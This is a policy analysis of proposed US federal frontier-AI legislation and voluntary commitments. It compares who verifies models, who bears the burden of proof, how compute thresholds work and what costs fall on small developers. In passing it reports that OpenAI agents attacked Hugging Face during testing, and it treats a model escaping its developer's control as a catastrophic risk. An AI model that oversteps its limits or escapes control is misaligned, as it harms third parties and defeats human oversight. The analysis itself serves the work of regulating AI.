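The words "single incident" matter more than the ratio. Because of them, a chatbot that contributed to 1,000 separate suicides would not pose a catastrophic risk under any of these definitions. An earlier draft of the federal bill, the Great American AI Act, left those words out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

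The harm must also result from the model helping with a weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition would therefore probably exclude a dosing assistant that killed 100 patients by mistake, or a faulty AI system that caused another computer outage like CrowdStrike's. European law would probably treat the dosing assistant as high-risk because of its use.

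### Approval in practice and the White House Accord

The US government already holds back some frontier models without a licensing law. OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request (quoted by the Center for American Progress). In July 2026 the administration cleared the model for a broad launch. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria".

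This puts the burden on developers without telling them what they have to prove, so they can't plan their tests around the standard, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating competitors equally. But it lets the government respond quickly to a danger that no statute describes.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September, relies on auditors instead of approval. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will have to start without them.

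In September, a coalition of advocacy groups that includes ARI told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow. It asked for mandatory independent audits and for models to be examined both before companies use them internally and before they sell them. That summer's incidents support examining models before internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late.

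### Four proposals for a federal law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. Three months earlier, Senate negotiators had been working on a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

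| Proposal | Who checks the model | How the government can stop it | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers, for the largest developers | Temporary emergency orders | The government, at a hearing |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | By refusing approval | The developer |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | By blocking release, or by emergency order | The developer must meet set standards; the government must find a model unacceptably dangerous |
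| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | With a court's agreement | The government, in court |

The FRONTIER Act relies most on assessments that continue after release. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the July version has three tiers of developer, measured over the previous three years.

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks by the time of release, and must report critical safety incidents.
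- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an audit every year.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verifier, which can see their records at any time.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version in November. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

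The verifier's test in the July text resembles a calculation of expected cost. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The test would rule out the $1 trillion case discussed earlier, where even a model that passed its assessment would do more harm than good. But it doesn't require every safeguard that is worth its cost. Suppose a model would bring $500 million in benefits and $400 million in expected catastrophic harm. It would pass even if a $10 million safeguard could prevent $300 million of that harm.

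Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. OpenAI had already advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before sale, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports.

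The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Republican sponsor Celeste Maloy says in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Under the draft, government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and before release. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

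Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, its main requirements would begin in July 2028, although the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. At the pace of 2026, developers could release several generations of models before the main requirements began.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, which leaked in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder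 to stop than it is now. The draft would give developers more protection than they have when officials hold a model back without saying why.

### How much the burden of proof matters

The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which is common with AI. Even a long test that finds no faults can miss a rare one, as Kaur's calculations showed. The developer then can't show that the model is safe, and the government can't show that it is dangerous. The MONITOR Act would keep such a model off the market, while Anthropic's draft would let it go on sale.

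The best rule depends on how much damage each mistake would do. If wrongly releasing a model would do 100 times as much damage as wrongly blocking one, society should hold back any model with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. A court that allowed a block only when harm was more likely than not would let through every model with a risk between 1% and 50%. An approval body that insisted on 99.9% confidence in a model's safety would block models with a risk between 0.1% and 1%, which society would be better off releasing.

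The government may have less to prove under the FRONTIER Act than the term "imminent catastrophic risk" implies. The July text defines such a risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. The Commerce Secretary would therefore have to prove a serious risk, not that a disaster was likely. A 5% chance might be enough, although a court would have to decide what "material" means.

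The Secretary could also issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary finding, for up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. If a delay costs society $200 million a month, as in the earlier example with a rival, a mistaken 45-day order would cost about $300 million.

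A less dramatic incident might not justify any order. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events. Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if it harmed nobody. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have to be reported, but the Secretary could suspend the model only by showing that something much worse might follow soon.

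Under the July text, a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. A verifier that approved a safety case without reading it, as QinetiQ did for the Nimrod, would risk its business. But developers would still choose and hire their own verifiers, which would have little to gain from driving customers away. Under the bill, a congressional watchdog would therefore report each year on whether verifiers remain independent.

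### The case for assessing a few large developers

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that only a few companies build models that could cause a catastrophe, so the law can exempt everyone else. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its original sponsors, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that it targets "only the handful of companies" doing the most advanced work. These developers could cause accidents too large for liability alone to control.

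Assessing so few models is affordable. If ten developers each released four frontier models a year, and each model's safety case cost $10 million, the total would be $400 million a year. Suppose the models together had a 5% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the assessments halved it. The assessments would then break even if the disaster would cost $16 billion. If delay cost another $100 million per model, the total would rise to $4.4 billion, and the disaster would have to cost $176 billion. Assessing a few developers is therefore much easier to justify if they can do most of the work before a model is ready.

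Assessments also need methods that can detect risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its most important requirements, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that don't yet exist. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees this as a reason to license independent verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Verifiers can change their methods as models change. But licensing them doesn't produce the missing methods, and verifiers in a new market may compete for clients by making their assessments less demanding.

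### The burden on new companies

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $10 million safety case would take 20% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 million, but only 0.2% for one that earns $5 billion. Large developers can also keep earning money from their existing products during a delay, whereas a new company may have only one model to sell. This could reduce competition, which would make delays worse for users.

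The objection is weaker for frontier models than for most AI products, because $10 million is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also requires little of developers in its lowest tier. The Act might still cover some companies unintentionally, because it counts a model's original training as well as later changes. A start-up that downloaded a frontier model and adjusted it slightly might count as a frontier developer, although its duties would be light.

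If a law exempts companies with little revenue, a small company that trained a dangerous model could escape both a demanding assessment and, because it has few assets, most of the cost of an accident. A laboratory could spend $20 billion on research in three years without selling anything and still avoid the upper two tiers. A law could close this gap by applying the heavier duties to any developer that exceeds either the revenue threshold or the spending threshold, rather than only to those that exceed both.

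### Can computing power mark the line?

Before releasing a model, a developer knows how much computing power was used to train it, and a regulator can check the figure without predicting how people will use the model. However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A specialised biology model might be dangerous even if its training took far less than 10²⁶ operations, while a much larger model with good safeguards could be fairly safe.

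The threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 10²⁵ in 2028. A dangerous model could then fall below the American threshold while remaining around the European one. The FRONTIER Act's July text requires officials to review the threshold every two years but allows them only to raise it. That protects companies from rules that gradually spread to ordinary AI, but officials could not lower the threshold to cover smaller models that had become dangerous.

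A better rule could use computing power to decide which models need a small initial assessment, then use the results to decide which need a full safety case. Google already does something similar under its own framework. Because the initial assessment would be cheap, its threshold could be lower, such as 10²⁵ operations, without making every developer above it pay for a full safety case. The assessment would miss some dangers, but it would sort models by what they can do instead of by what their developers spent or earned.
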